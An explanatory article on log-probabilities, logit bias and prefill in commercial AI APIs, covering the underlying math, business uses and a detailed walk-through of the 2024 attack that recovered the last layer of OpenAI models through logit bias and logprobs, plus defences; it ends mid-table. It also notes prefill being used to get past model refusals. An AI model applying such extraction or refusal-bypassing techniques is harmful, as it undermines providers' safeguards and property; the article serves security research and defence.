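# Why AI providers' APIs differ in offering prefill, logit bias and log-probabilities

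## What log-probabilities, logit bias and prefill are, and who uses them

Most businesses that build on a large language model don't have their own copy of it. Their software sends a request through an application programming interface (API) to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs the model on its servers and sends back text. Depending on the provider and the model, the request may also ask for the probabilities behind the answer (log-probabilities), make chosen words more or less likely (logit bias), or supply the first words of the answer for the model to continue (prefill). Providers differ in which of these features they offer. Following how a model produces a single token helps show what a provider gives or withholds with each one.

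### How a model produces one token

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. The server then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The server repeats these steps 500 times to write a 500-token answer.

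Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Most APIs let the customer adjust how tokens are drawn through sampling parameters. Temperature divides every logit by a chosen number before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of A rises to 0.867 and that of C falls to 0.016. At 2, the highest value that OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference allows, the three probabilities move closer together, to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The top_p setting keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. In Microsoft's (2023) example, "The cat climbed up the", if "tree", "roof" and "wall" add up to about 90%, a top_p of 90% restricts the choice to those three. In the example with A, B and C, the same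 setting would drop C, because A and B already reach 0.910. The top_k setting instead keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

### Log-probabilities and logit bias

The log-probability of a token, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of its probability, $\ln p_i$. For A, B and C the values are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 1, and more negative values mean less likely tokens.

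The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes a tiny number. Logarithms are more convenient because they turn the product into a sum. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains that adding up a sequence's logprobs and exponentiating the total gives the sequence's probability. For two tokens, logprobs of −0.408 and −1.408 sum to −1.816, which gives a joint probability of about 0.163.

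The differences between logprobs are the same as the differences between logits (exactly 1 in the example). A list of logprobs therefore gives the model's raw scores up to one unknown constant, which is why it can help someone trying to steal a model's parameters. Providers that return logprobs usually return them only for the k most likely tokens at each position, known as the top k. OpenAI limits k to 20.

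Logit bias works in the other direction, from the customer to the model. The customer picks a token and a number $b_i$, and the server adds the number to that token's logit before softmax:

$$p_i' = \frac{e^{z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}}$$

A bias of +2 on C lifts its logit from 0 to 2, level with A:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Logit after bias | Probability after bias | Log-probability after bias |
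|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | −0.408 | 2 | 0.422 | −0.862 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | −1.408 | 1 | 0.155 | −1.862 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | −2.408 | 2 | 0.422 | −0.862 |

A and B both lose probability even though their logits are unchanged, and A remains 2.718 times as likely as B. In general, a bias of $b$ multiplies a token's odds by $e^b$. C's odds rise from about 0.099 to 0.731, a factor of 7.39.

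OpenAI accepts logit bias values from −100 to 100. At those extremes, the bias divides or multiplies a token's odds by around $10^{43}$, so −100 effectively bans the token and 100 effectively forces it. Smaller adjustments need values much closer to zero. An OpenAI help article gives the example of getting the word "microwave" into the text of a website for microwave recipes. A bias of 1, which multiplies the odds by roughly 2.7, often had no visible effect. A bias of 10 multiplies them by roughly 22,000 and brought the word in too often, while 5 multiplies them by roughly 148 and worked.

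### Prefill

A chat request is a list of messages, each labeled with whose turn it is. The server joins them into one text with markers between the turns, ends it with a marker that opens the model's turn, and lets the model continue. The model computes its logits from that text, regardless of who wrote each part, so a customer who can write into the model's turns can steer what the model writes next.

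"Prefill" usually means partial-turn prefill, in which the customer writes the start of the current answer and the server leaves the turn open for the model to continue. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives a harmless example. The customer asks for the Latin for "ant" and offers three options, of which (C) is Formicidae. The customer then starts the reply with "The answer is (" and limits the output to one token. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returns only "C".

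In full-turn prefill, the customer writes complete answers in the model's name and places them in the conversation history. The same guide shows a conversation with a greeting, a prewritten "Hello!" in Claude's name, and then a request to describe language models. Anthropic's API ordinarily keeps no memory between requests, so the customer has to send the whole history each time, and Anthropic notes that the earlier answers need not have come from Claude. A company might use this to show the model three sample answers in the house style before asking the real question.

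A provider can block one of these two kinds of prefill and allow the other. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject a partial answer at the end of the list, but its *Prompting best practices* confirms that customers may still add messages in the model's name elsewhere in the conversation.

### Ordinary uses

The main commercial use of logprobs is as a confidence score. In one test, OpenAI had GPT-4o mini sort news headlines into technology, politics, sports and art. For two headlines, the model gave its chosen label a probability of almost 100%. For a third, about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, it gave art 97.23% and sports 1.39%. A business can automatically accept labels above some threshold and send the rest to a person. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* recommends the same routine, with 90% as an example threshold, and adds a check that flags an answer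 when the two most likely labels have nearly equal logprobs.

A high score doesn't make an answer right, as an example in OpenAI's own guide shows. The model reads an article on the mathematician Ada Lovelace and judges whether the article has enough information to answer various questions. For a question that the article covers only in part, the model gave "True" a probability of 99.59%. A business therefore still has to check its thresholds against cases where it knows the correct answer.

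Autocomplete programs also use logprobs, showing a suggestion only if its probability is high enough. Perplexity, which measures how predictable a text was to the model, is the exponential of the negative average logprob. Researchers who test models use logprobs in other statistical analyses.

People mostly use logit bias to ban words or force a choice. Given the words "Once upon a", a model will nearly always continue with "time". OpenAI shows how to prevent this with two biases of −100, one for "time" with a space in front of it and one for "time" without, because these are different tokens. Anyone who wants to ban a word has to find all the tokens from which the model could build it. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, an early guide from the makers of the text game AI Dungeon, lists " Paris" as a candidate next token with a logprob of −0.88 (41%) and the fragment "par" as a separate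 candidate at −2.04 (13%).

To force a choice between labels, the customer gives each permitted label the same large bias and limits the answer to one token. Equal biases don't change the ratio between the labels' probabilities, so the label the model rated more likely remains more likely. With +100 on both B and C in the worked example, A's probability falls to almost zero, while B's is 0.731 and C's is 0.269. In *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer moving products from OpenAI to Google's Gemini models asked for logit bias to ban words and do yes-or-no classification. The same customer asked Google to publish the tokenizer for its newer models, since logit bias is of little use without a way to look up token numbers.

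Prefill has had the widest range of uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, written when the company still promoted prefill, advised customers to open the answer with a curly bracket so that Claude would produce a JSON object (a standard data format) without an introduction. It also suggested opening with a character's name in square brackets to keep Claude in character during role-play. Customers also used prefill to resume answers that had been cut off, to insert reminders into long conversations, and to get past refusals of innocent requests.

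Exact continuation matters to some developers. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, a developer wanted to stop an answer midway, insert a few letters, and have the model continue from there. Sending "Continue" as a new user message gave inconsistent results.

### What structured outputs cover

Several of these uses now have a dedicated replacement. Structured outputs force the answer to fit a format the customer supplies, usually a JSON schema, which lists the fields an answer must have and the values each may take. The server usually does this with something like a logit bias recalculated at every step, ruling out each token that would break the format and letting the model choose among the rest. OpenAI offers this feature, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a version that also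 guarantees responses match the schema. OpenAI also accepts custom grammars for the input to a tool (a function the model can call), which allows formats other than JSON.

| Ordinary use | Feature behind it | Do structured outputs cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | Prefill | Yes |
| Choice from a fixed list of labels | Logit bias or prefill | Yes |
| Answer without introductory remarks | Prefill | Largely; a plain instruction often suffices |
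| Confidence score for a label | Log-probabilities | No |
| Banning or favouring a word in free prose | Logit bias | No |
| Continuing a text from an exact point | Prefill | No |
| Keeping a character, or refreshing reminders | Prefill | No |
| Getting past needless refusals | Prefill | No |

A schema can include a field for the model's confidence, but the model generates that number as text, so it may not match the probability the model gave to the label.

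For the uses of prefill that a schema can't handle, Anthropic recommends ordinary prompting. Reminders go in the user's message. To resume an interrupted answer, the customer quotes its last words in a new message and asks Claude to continue. This will often be good enough, but the model is starting a new turn, so its first token isn't guaranteed to follow directly from the old text. On refusals, Anthropic says that newer models refuse more appropriately and that a clear prompt should be enough.

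### An API as a product surface, and three kinds of access

A model computes logits for every token whether or not anyone asks for them. The software around the model controls what the customer can see or change by accepting some fields in a request and rejecting others. The provider can therefore switch each feature on or off for each model.

Providers routinely support different parameters on different models. OpenAI warns that support can differ particularly for newer reasoning models, which write intermediate reasoning before they answer. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who used logprobs to score answers drawn from retrieved documents reports having to remove the setting when moving from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. Support for other controls also varies. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* announces that this model returns an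 error when a request forces it to call a tool.

These differences also affect research. *DECK* (2026), a study of false statements by language models, used logprob-based methods on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model that the researchers ran themselves. They left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of that part because Anthropic's API returned no logprobs for it, and used it only to judge answers.

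People who test models for safety sort access into three kinds, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out definitions that many of the later disputes turn on:

- Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and observe outputs, with no view of the model's internals.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals or some control over them, such as log-probabilities, logits or a choice of sampling method.
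- White-box access is full access, including the model's internal activations and gradients and the ability to retrain it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Charnock and colleagues class logprobs as grey-box, and logit bias also belongs there if it is treated as a change to sampling. Their table doesn't list prefill, but it seems to fit best under black-box because it involves only text input and output, even though it gives the user unusual control. The labels vary across fields, and *DECK* calls any method that uses logprobs "white-box".

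### Four candidate reasons

Providers have published reasons for some of their choices about these features, and outsiders have inferred reasons for others. Four candidates come up:

- Misuse: a feature may help a user get around a model's safeguards, for instance by writing the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue.
- Copying: a feature may help a rival recover a model's parameters or train another model on its outputs (distillation), the concern that Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives for limiting edits to conversations that contain Claude's reasoning.
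- Product design: a feature may fit badly with the way newer models work, or the provider may think that something else now does its job.
- The needs of evaluators: a feature may be necessary for testing a model properly, as with the safety studies that, according to Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, often rely on prefilling model outputs.

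## The 2024 attack that recovered part of OpenAI's models through the API

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, March 2024) showed that a customer could compute part of a commercial language model from ordinary API answers. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, recovered the complete last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They needed only logit bias and log-probabilities, and both OpenAI and Google restricted these features in response.

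The attack recovers the model's actual parameters. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, calls this type of attack "exact extraction" and distinguishes it from functional imitation, or distillation.

### Why the outputs give away the model's width

A language model does nearly all its work on a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of that list is the hidden dimension, or width, $h$. In the last step the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$ to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary:

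$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here $g(p)$ is the hidden state that the model computes from the prompt $p$. The last layer is the matrix $W$, which has $l$ rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and $h$ columns, where $h$ is the model's width. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's Llama models, for example, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192, and GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

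Every list of logits therefore comes from only $h$ numbers, however long the list is. In the example with tokens A, B and C, if the hidden state is a single number and $W$ is the column (2, 1, 0), a hidden state of 1 gives the logits 2, 1 and 0. A hidden state of 3 gives 6, 3 and 0, and −1 gives −2, −1 and 0. Each list has three entries, but all the lists lie on one line in three-dimensional space, so someone who saw a few of them could work out that the hidden state has one dimension. Likewise, if a model has 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, its logits always lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 100,000-dimensional space.

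To measure the width, the attacker sends $n$ random prompts, with $n$ larger than $h$, and makes the logit vectors the columns of a matrix $Q$. Each column is $W$ times a hidden state, so $Q = WH$, where $H$ holds the $n$ hidden states. The rank of $Q$ is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. It can't exceed $h$, and it equals $h$ if $W$ and $H$ both have rank $h$, which is almost always true in practice. After about $h$ prompts, every new logit vector is a linear combination of the earlier ones.

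Computers round numbers, so with real data the combinations are never quite exact. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in which the columns vary and calculates a singular value for each, measuring how much the columns vary along it. About $h$ of these values are large and the rest are tiny values caused by rounding, so the attacker estimates $h$ by looking for the biggest drop between neighbouring values.

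Carlini and colleagues first tried this on open-weight models, where they could check the answer. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the drop came at the 2,047th value. The method was off by at most 1 for five of six models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the official 768. The researchers inspected that model and found that its hidden states actually vary in only 757 directions at its default precision.

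The attacker can find the width without the whole vocabulary, because the logits of any fixed set of slightly more than $h$ tokens almost always have the same rank as the logits of all tokens. Finding the width therefore costs much less than recovering the layer itself.

### From the width to the last layer

The same calculation also yields the layer. Singular value decomposition writes $Q$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values and the attacker keeps only the first $h$ of them. Multiplying both sides by $V$ gives

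$$U\Sigma = QV = W(HV) = WG$$

where $G = HV$ is a square matrix with $h$ rows and columns. The attacker can compute the left-hand side, and it equals the last layer multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix.

More queries can't remove $G$ completely, because models with different parameters can give identical answers. Replacing $W$ with $WG$ and every hidden state $g$ with $G^{-1}g$ leaves the logits unchanged, since $(WG)(G^{-1}g) = Wg$. The attacker therefore recovers the layer only up to an unknown change of coordinates. In the one-number example, a layer of (2, 1, 0) with a hidden state of 3 gives the same logits as a layer of (6, 3, 0) with a hidden state of 1.

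The researchers tested the result on the open-weight models by searching for the $G$ that brought the stolen matrix closest to the true one and measuring the remaining error, which ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006. A randomly initialised layer would have had an error of about 0.02.

### Reading the logits through a restricted API

The attack as described so far assumes that the attacker can see every logit, but no production API the researchers knew of allowed that. OpenAI returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens and let customers bias up to 300 tokens per request. These two features were enough for the attack, because a large bias can push any token into the top five.

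Let $R$ be the model's most likely token and $i$ the token the attacker wants to measure. The attacker adds a bias $B$ to $i$ and reads both logprobs, $y_R$ and $y_i$, from the same answer. Both contain the same normalising sum $S$ from the softmax:

$$y_R = z_R - \ln S, \qquad y_i = z_i + B - \ln S$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes $S$ and leaves $y_R - y_i = z_R - z_i - B$, so

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

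Carlini and colleagues print a minus sign before $B$, which doesn't follow from their own definitions and looks like a mistake. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, derive an equivalent formula with the sign used here. The three-token example also shows that this sign is correct. With a bias of 2 on C, the logprobs of A and C are both −0.862, so their difference is 0. Adding the bias gives 2, which is the true gap between A's logit of 2 and C's logit of 0. Subtracting it would give −2, which would make C more likely than A.

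The reference token takes one of the five places, so each request reveals four new logits. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker must send 25,000 requests per prompt, and the attack requires more than $h$ prompts. The researchers cut the number of requests by giving one token the largest bias, so that the model wrote it repeatedly, and giving four other tokens a slightly smaller bias that kept them in the top five. Each repetition lengthens the text, which then serves as a new prompt, so one request reveals four logits for each of several prompts.

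They also worked out what an attacker could do with less. Suppose the provider returns only the top token's logprob and allows no bias except −1. Lowering token $i$ by 1 shrinks the normalising sum a little, so the top token's logprob rises from $y_R$ to $y_R'$. The size of the rise gives the original probability of token $i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\,y_R - y_R'} - 1}{1/e - 1}$$

In the example, a bias of −1 on C raises A's logprob from −0.4076 to −0.3490. The formula then gives 0.090 as C's probability, even though C never appeared in the answer.

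An attacker can measure the gaps between logits using logit bias, without logprobs. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the token with the highest logit. The attacker raises the bias on C until the answer switches from A to C, which happens at 2, the gap between their logits. The attacker can find that point quickly by halving the range with each request. Biasing many tokens at once is more efficient, because the token the model picks must have a biased logit at least as high as all the others, so one answer yields many inequalities.

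The researchers compared six versions of the attack. Bits of precision are the binary digits on which the recovered and true logits agree.

| Method | Logprobs it needs | Bits of precision | Requests per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens against a reference token | Top 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five tokens, no reference | Top 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Bias of −1 only | Top 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Search on one token at a time | None | 7.2 | 10.0 |
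| Search on many tokens | None | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Search on many tokens, better-chosen biases | None | 18.0 | 3.7 |

In theory, the second method should outperform the first, but rounding errors force it to repeat requests. The best method without logprobs needs about 15 times as many requests as the best method with them, so it is slower and more expensive, but its 18 bits of precision is still very high. Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers calculated that any method without logprobs would need at least about half as many requests as theirs.

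### What the attack recovered

With OpenAI's prior permission, researchers attacked five of its models. They found the hidden dimension of all five and also recovered the final projection layer of the two oldest, ada and babbage.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
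| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that every width was correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the two widths for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model family then behind ChatGPT, and they deleted the data afterwards. The recovered layers of ada and babbage differed from the real ones by 0.0005 and 0.0007 on the same error measure as before. The researchers could also tell from the pattern of singular values, computed from the logprobs, which of two common methods ada and babbage use to normalise the hidden state.

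Google's PaLM-2 offered the same kind of access, and the researchers list it as vulnerable. They published no measurements of it because they had advance permission only for the OpenAI models.

### A second team with the same idea

Finlayson and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, found the same weakness independently and published in the same month. They did give an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full sets of probabilities from a version of the model released shortly before, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guess that the true width is 4,096, because model widths are usually powers of two and a few hundred corrupted answers would push the count up. Since most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, they suggest that gpt-3.5-turbo uses a similar number for each token.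 This is plausible, but it depends on their guess about the width, and their measurement alone shows only that the width is at most about 4,650.

OpenAI's API gave slightly different probabilities when the researchers repeated a request, possibly because different machines were answering. They therefore left two tokens unbiased in every request and used the gap between their logprobs to sort the results by which variant had answered.

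Carlini and colleagues concentrate on defences, while Finlayson and colleagues call the leak a feature, because each model's subspace works as a signature that outsiders can check. If the logits change but the subspace doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. Outsiders could also use the signature to catch a company selling access to someone else's open-weight model in breach of its licence. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that providers had no need to change their APIs.

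Later work has made this kind of auditing cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that detects small changes to a model from the average logprobs of a single output token. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the number format of a model's logits from one answer. GPT-4 appears to use 32-bit numbers and GPT-4o a 16-bit format. A customer could use this method to detect a provider quietly switching to cheaper, less precise arithmetic. Neither method works if the provider withholds logprobs.

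### Defences and what they cost users

Removing logit bias would stop every version of the attack in the paper. Anthropic's models weren't exposed because it had never offered logit bias. Without the feature, customers can't ban words or force a choice between labels, and researchers lose a tool for steering a model's output and imitating fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues warn that unrestricted temperature and top_k settings might also leak logits.

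A milder option is to replace logit bias with a list of tokens the model may not use. Customers could still ban words but could no longer make a word slightly more likely. The researchers say this would prevent the attack, but it might not if the list could be very long and the API calculated logprobs after applying it. An attacker could then ban the most likely tokens, read the logprobs of the next most likely ones, and repeat this through the vocabulary. A short list, or logprobs calculated before the ban, would prevent this.

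The provider can also keep both logit bias and log-probabilities but refuse to combine them in one request. Most customers would hardly notice, except those who use bias to limit the answer to a few labels and then read the probability of each. The attack still works with the search methods, at roughly ten times the cost. Finlayson and colleagues think this protection is weaker than it looks, because an attacker who already knows the subspace can measure about $h$ logits for a new prompt and calculate the rest. The first person to find the subspace can also publish it for everyone else.

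Adding noise to the logits protects the layer better than the width, but it also makes logprobs less accurate for customers who use them as confidence scores. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to the logits of a toy model with a width of 64. The error in the stolen layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack recovered the correct width every time, even when the noise was about as large as the logits. Companies already round weights to save memory, but this doesn't help. When Carlini and colleagues stored the weights of Llama 7B in 8 and then 4 bits, the attack worked as well as before.

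An attacker can also remove fresh random noise by repeating a request and averaging the results. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) found that this took around 40 repeats. They propose calculating the noise from the hidden state and a secret key, so that the same prompt always gets the same noise and repeating it gives the attacker no new information. Several simple versions failed, including adding one fixed set of noise values to every answer, which left the width visible, and multiplying the logits by random factors, which damaged the model's output without hiding the width. Their preferred version first reshapes the logits in a way that keeps their order, then adds the keyed noise. It withstood every attack they tried and kept output quality high.

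The attacker needs at least $h$ logits for each prompt, so limiting the number of requests per prompt that use logit bias could also prevent the attack in principle. Carlini and colleagues see several problems. The provider would have to choose the limit without reference to the model's real width, or the limit would reveal the width. It would have to keep a record of every request. Because an attacker can open many accounts, it would also have to count requests across all customers, which creates a privacy risk.

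Some defences change the model instead of the API. The researchers padded the last layer of GPT-2 Small with extra directions and fed them random noise, so that an attacker would measure the model's width as 1,024 instead of 768, with no loss to customers. A more thorough fix is an architecture whose logits don't lie in a small subspace, but that requires enlarging the final layer considerably or training a new kind of model.

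### What OpenAI and Google changed

The researchers had the basic idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the companies in December. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google made changes after the standard 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI did so on March 3, 2024.

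OpenAI kept both features, but logit bias no longer changes the logprobs that the API returns. It still affects which token the model picks. In the three-token example, a bias of 2 on C still makes the model choose C as often as A, but the reported logprobs stay at −0.408 for A and −2.408 for C. With a real vocabulary, the API returns logprobs for only the top few tokens, and a bias can't add another token to that list, so the attacker can't read that token's logprob.

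Customers learned of the change when their programs stopped working. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer who had been setting a bias of 100 on certain tokens so that only those would appear in the top logprobs asked how to get around the change. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, noticed that the API now returned up to 20 logprobs instead of 5. The longer list doesn't make the attack possible again, because the attacker needs logits for the same thousand or more tokens on every prompt, and the model's own probabilities now determine which 20 appear.

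According to the blog post, both OpenAI and Google limited requests that combine logprobs with logit bias, but neither the post nor the paper gives more detail about Google's change.

It is fairly certain that both companies made the changes in response to the attack. The paper says so and has authors from both companies, though this is the researchers' account and not an announcement by either company.

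OpenAI's change made the attack more expensive but did not stop it, because bias still affects the choice of token. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes the method that still works through OpenAI's API. The attacker runs the same search for the bias at which the answer switches, then subtracts that bias from the top token's logprob. For C, this gives a logprob of −0.408 − 2 = −2.408. Boyle and colleagues write that the major models no longer accept the requests that made the original attack possible, but also note that a search can still recover the logits.

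### How much the leak gives away

The last layer is a small part of a model. In Llama 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is 2% of the parameters. In Llama 65B the share is 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. The width hints at the model's total size, which companies like to keep secret, but Finlayson and colleagues say that knowing it wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model.

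An attacker could in theory recover more of the layer. Nearly all current models scale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last step, so the hidden states lie on a sphere and the logits lie on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Fitting that ellipsoid reduces the unknown matrix $G$ to a rotation or reflection. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates the cost of the API requests at OpenAI's prices, which grows slightly faster than the cube of the width. The requests would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. Fitting the ellipsoid would then take thousands of years for the largest of these, according to a rough extrapolation from widths of 256 and below.

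Carlini and colleagues know of no way to extend the attack to the layers beneath the last one. The argument above requires a plain matrix multiplication, so it doesn't apply to the earlier layers, which contain nonlinear steps. Khilar argues that a cleverer method wouldn't help, because the outputs don't contain the missing information. In a toy model whose inputs used only 8 of 64 dimensions, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one matrix could change without affecting any output. That explains why exact recovery is difficult, but real models are far more complex, and Khilar leaves a proof for them as an open problem.

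Copying a model's behaviour doesn't require its exact parameters, though, and logits may be more useful for this than the 2024 papers suggest. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that logits for whole continuations, not just for the next token, also lie close to a small subspace, and that the shape of the last layer doesn't explain this. They used this structure to produce coherent answers to a prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated and even nonsensical prompts. The same researchers' *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this structure from logit queries. The experiments used open-weight models, and a mathematically efficient algorithm can still be far too expensive to run against a commercial API. But the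 result gives companies a reason to protect their logits that is unrelated to the last layer.

Logprobs also reveal information about a model's input. *Better Language Model Inversion* uses them to reconstruct hidden prompts, such as the instructions a business gives a chatbot. For many businesses, a leaked prompt would be a bigger problem than a leak of the model's width. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that even the top 20 logits carry information about the input that the user's question didn't ask for. In a post on their work, Zhang and colleagues say that the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer return logprobs because of known vulnerabilities like these, though they don't attribute this explanation to the companies.

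## OpenAI: log-probabilities limited step by step

OpenAI's response to the extraction attack in March 2024 left both logprobs and logit bias available. Six months later, OpenAI restricted customers much more with o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which didn't support logprobs, logit bias or most sampling parameters. OpenAI has since allowed logprobs again on some models, provided the customer turns reasoning off. Its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, can't run with reasoning off and don't return logprobs. OpenAI's developer guides state these rules without giving a reason.

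### From GPT-3 to the chat interface

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers in 2020 with a "completions" interface. The customer sent text and the model continued it, with no messages or turns. Prefill needed no special feature, because a customer who wanted the answer to begin with "The capital is" could end the prompt with those words.

The interface returned logprobs for up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. Its echo setting returned the prompt together with the continuation. In *Confidence score for prompt response*, a 2023 thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports getting a logprob for every token of the input and the output.

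Logprobs for the input let a customer measure the probability of text the model hadn't written. To compare two answers to a question, the customer could send the question once with each answer and add up the logprobs of the answer's tokens. Researchers often score multiple-choice tests this way. In 2023 OpenAI began refusing requests that combined echo with logprobs. Customers then got logprobs only for the tokens the model generated and a few alternatives at each position, so they usually couldn't score an answer the model was unlikely to write.

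The same forum user doubted that logprobs made a good confidence score. The probability of a whole answer shrinks as the answer gets longer. For example, 100 tokens with a probability of 99% each have a joint probability of only 37%. A single unlikely but harmless choice, such as "and" instead of "the", also lowers the joint probability a lot. These objections apply much less to one-token labels, which businesses mostly use the scores for.

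OpenAI introduced the chat interface in March 2023 without logprobs and added them that December, again for up to five tokens per position. It later raised the limit to 20. According to the current reference, if the token the model wrote is not among the 20 most likely, OpenAI reports its logprob as −9999.0 instead of the real value. Programs have to treat this number as missing data, because one such token in a 50-token answer would otherwise bring the average logprob to about −200 and the perplexity to about $10^{87}$.

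The rule also closes a gap in the defence against the 2024 attack. OpenAI now reports logprobs as they were before the bias, so an attacker could otherwise use a large bias to force any token into the answer and read its true logprob. The rule limits this to tokens already in the top 20.

The range of logit bias values hasn't changed, but the current reference omits the limit of 300 tokens per request that applied at the time of the attack.

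OpenAI doesn't appear to have ever offered partial-turn prefill in chat. Customers can add complete answers to the conversation history as if the model had written them, but the API reference has no option for leaving the last one unfinished. With a similar feature, Predicted Outputs, the customer sends text that the answer is likely to contain, such as a file that needs a few edits, but the model can still write something else. The prediction only speeds up the parts that match, and the customer pays for the predicted tokens that don't.

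### The break with reasoning models

OpenAI stopped accepting temperature, top_p, the two penalties for repeated words, logprobs and logit bias with o1-preview in September 2024. The same restrictions applied to the later reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini, and to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in August 2025. Developers who had built confidence scores on GPT-4o mostly noticed the change with GPT-5, because it was the natural upgrade. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one of them asks whether logprobs will come back and what could replace them. Another user answers that no reasoning model has provided them since o1-preview.

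The same answer mentions an exception. OpenAI also sold gpt-5-chat-latest, the version of GPT-5 used in ChatGPT, which didn't return logprobs even though it answered without reasoning first. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user shares a working request to this model that bans the tokens for "json" and for the marks that open a code block. According to the code comments, logit bias took effect only with a temperature of 0 or 1 and a top_p of 1, and the model refused logprobs. So OpenAI kept logit bias but withheld logprobs on a model that had no reasoning for either feature to interfere with.

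### A partial return with GPT-5.1

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, let customers set the reasoning effort to "none", and logprobs worked again at that setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists temperature, top_p and logprobs as available only with effort "none". Including any of them at a higher effort returns an error, as does including them in any request to the original GPT-5 models. For customers who need higher effort, OpenAI suggests adjusting the reasoning effort, the level of detail or the maximum length instead, though none of these settings provides probabilities.

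GPT-5.2's default reasoning effort was "none", so customers could get logprobs without changing it. The default became "medium" with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

In practice the feature was unreliable. In spring 2026, users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* compared four models through the Responses API, OpenAI's newer interface. It has two relevant settings. One, called include, asks for the logprob of each token in the answer, and the other, top_logprobs, sets the number of likely tokens to list at each position. One user's tests gave these results:

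| Model | Include only | Top_logprobs only | Both, listing 1 token | Both, listing 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
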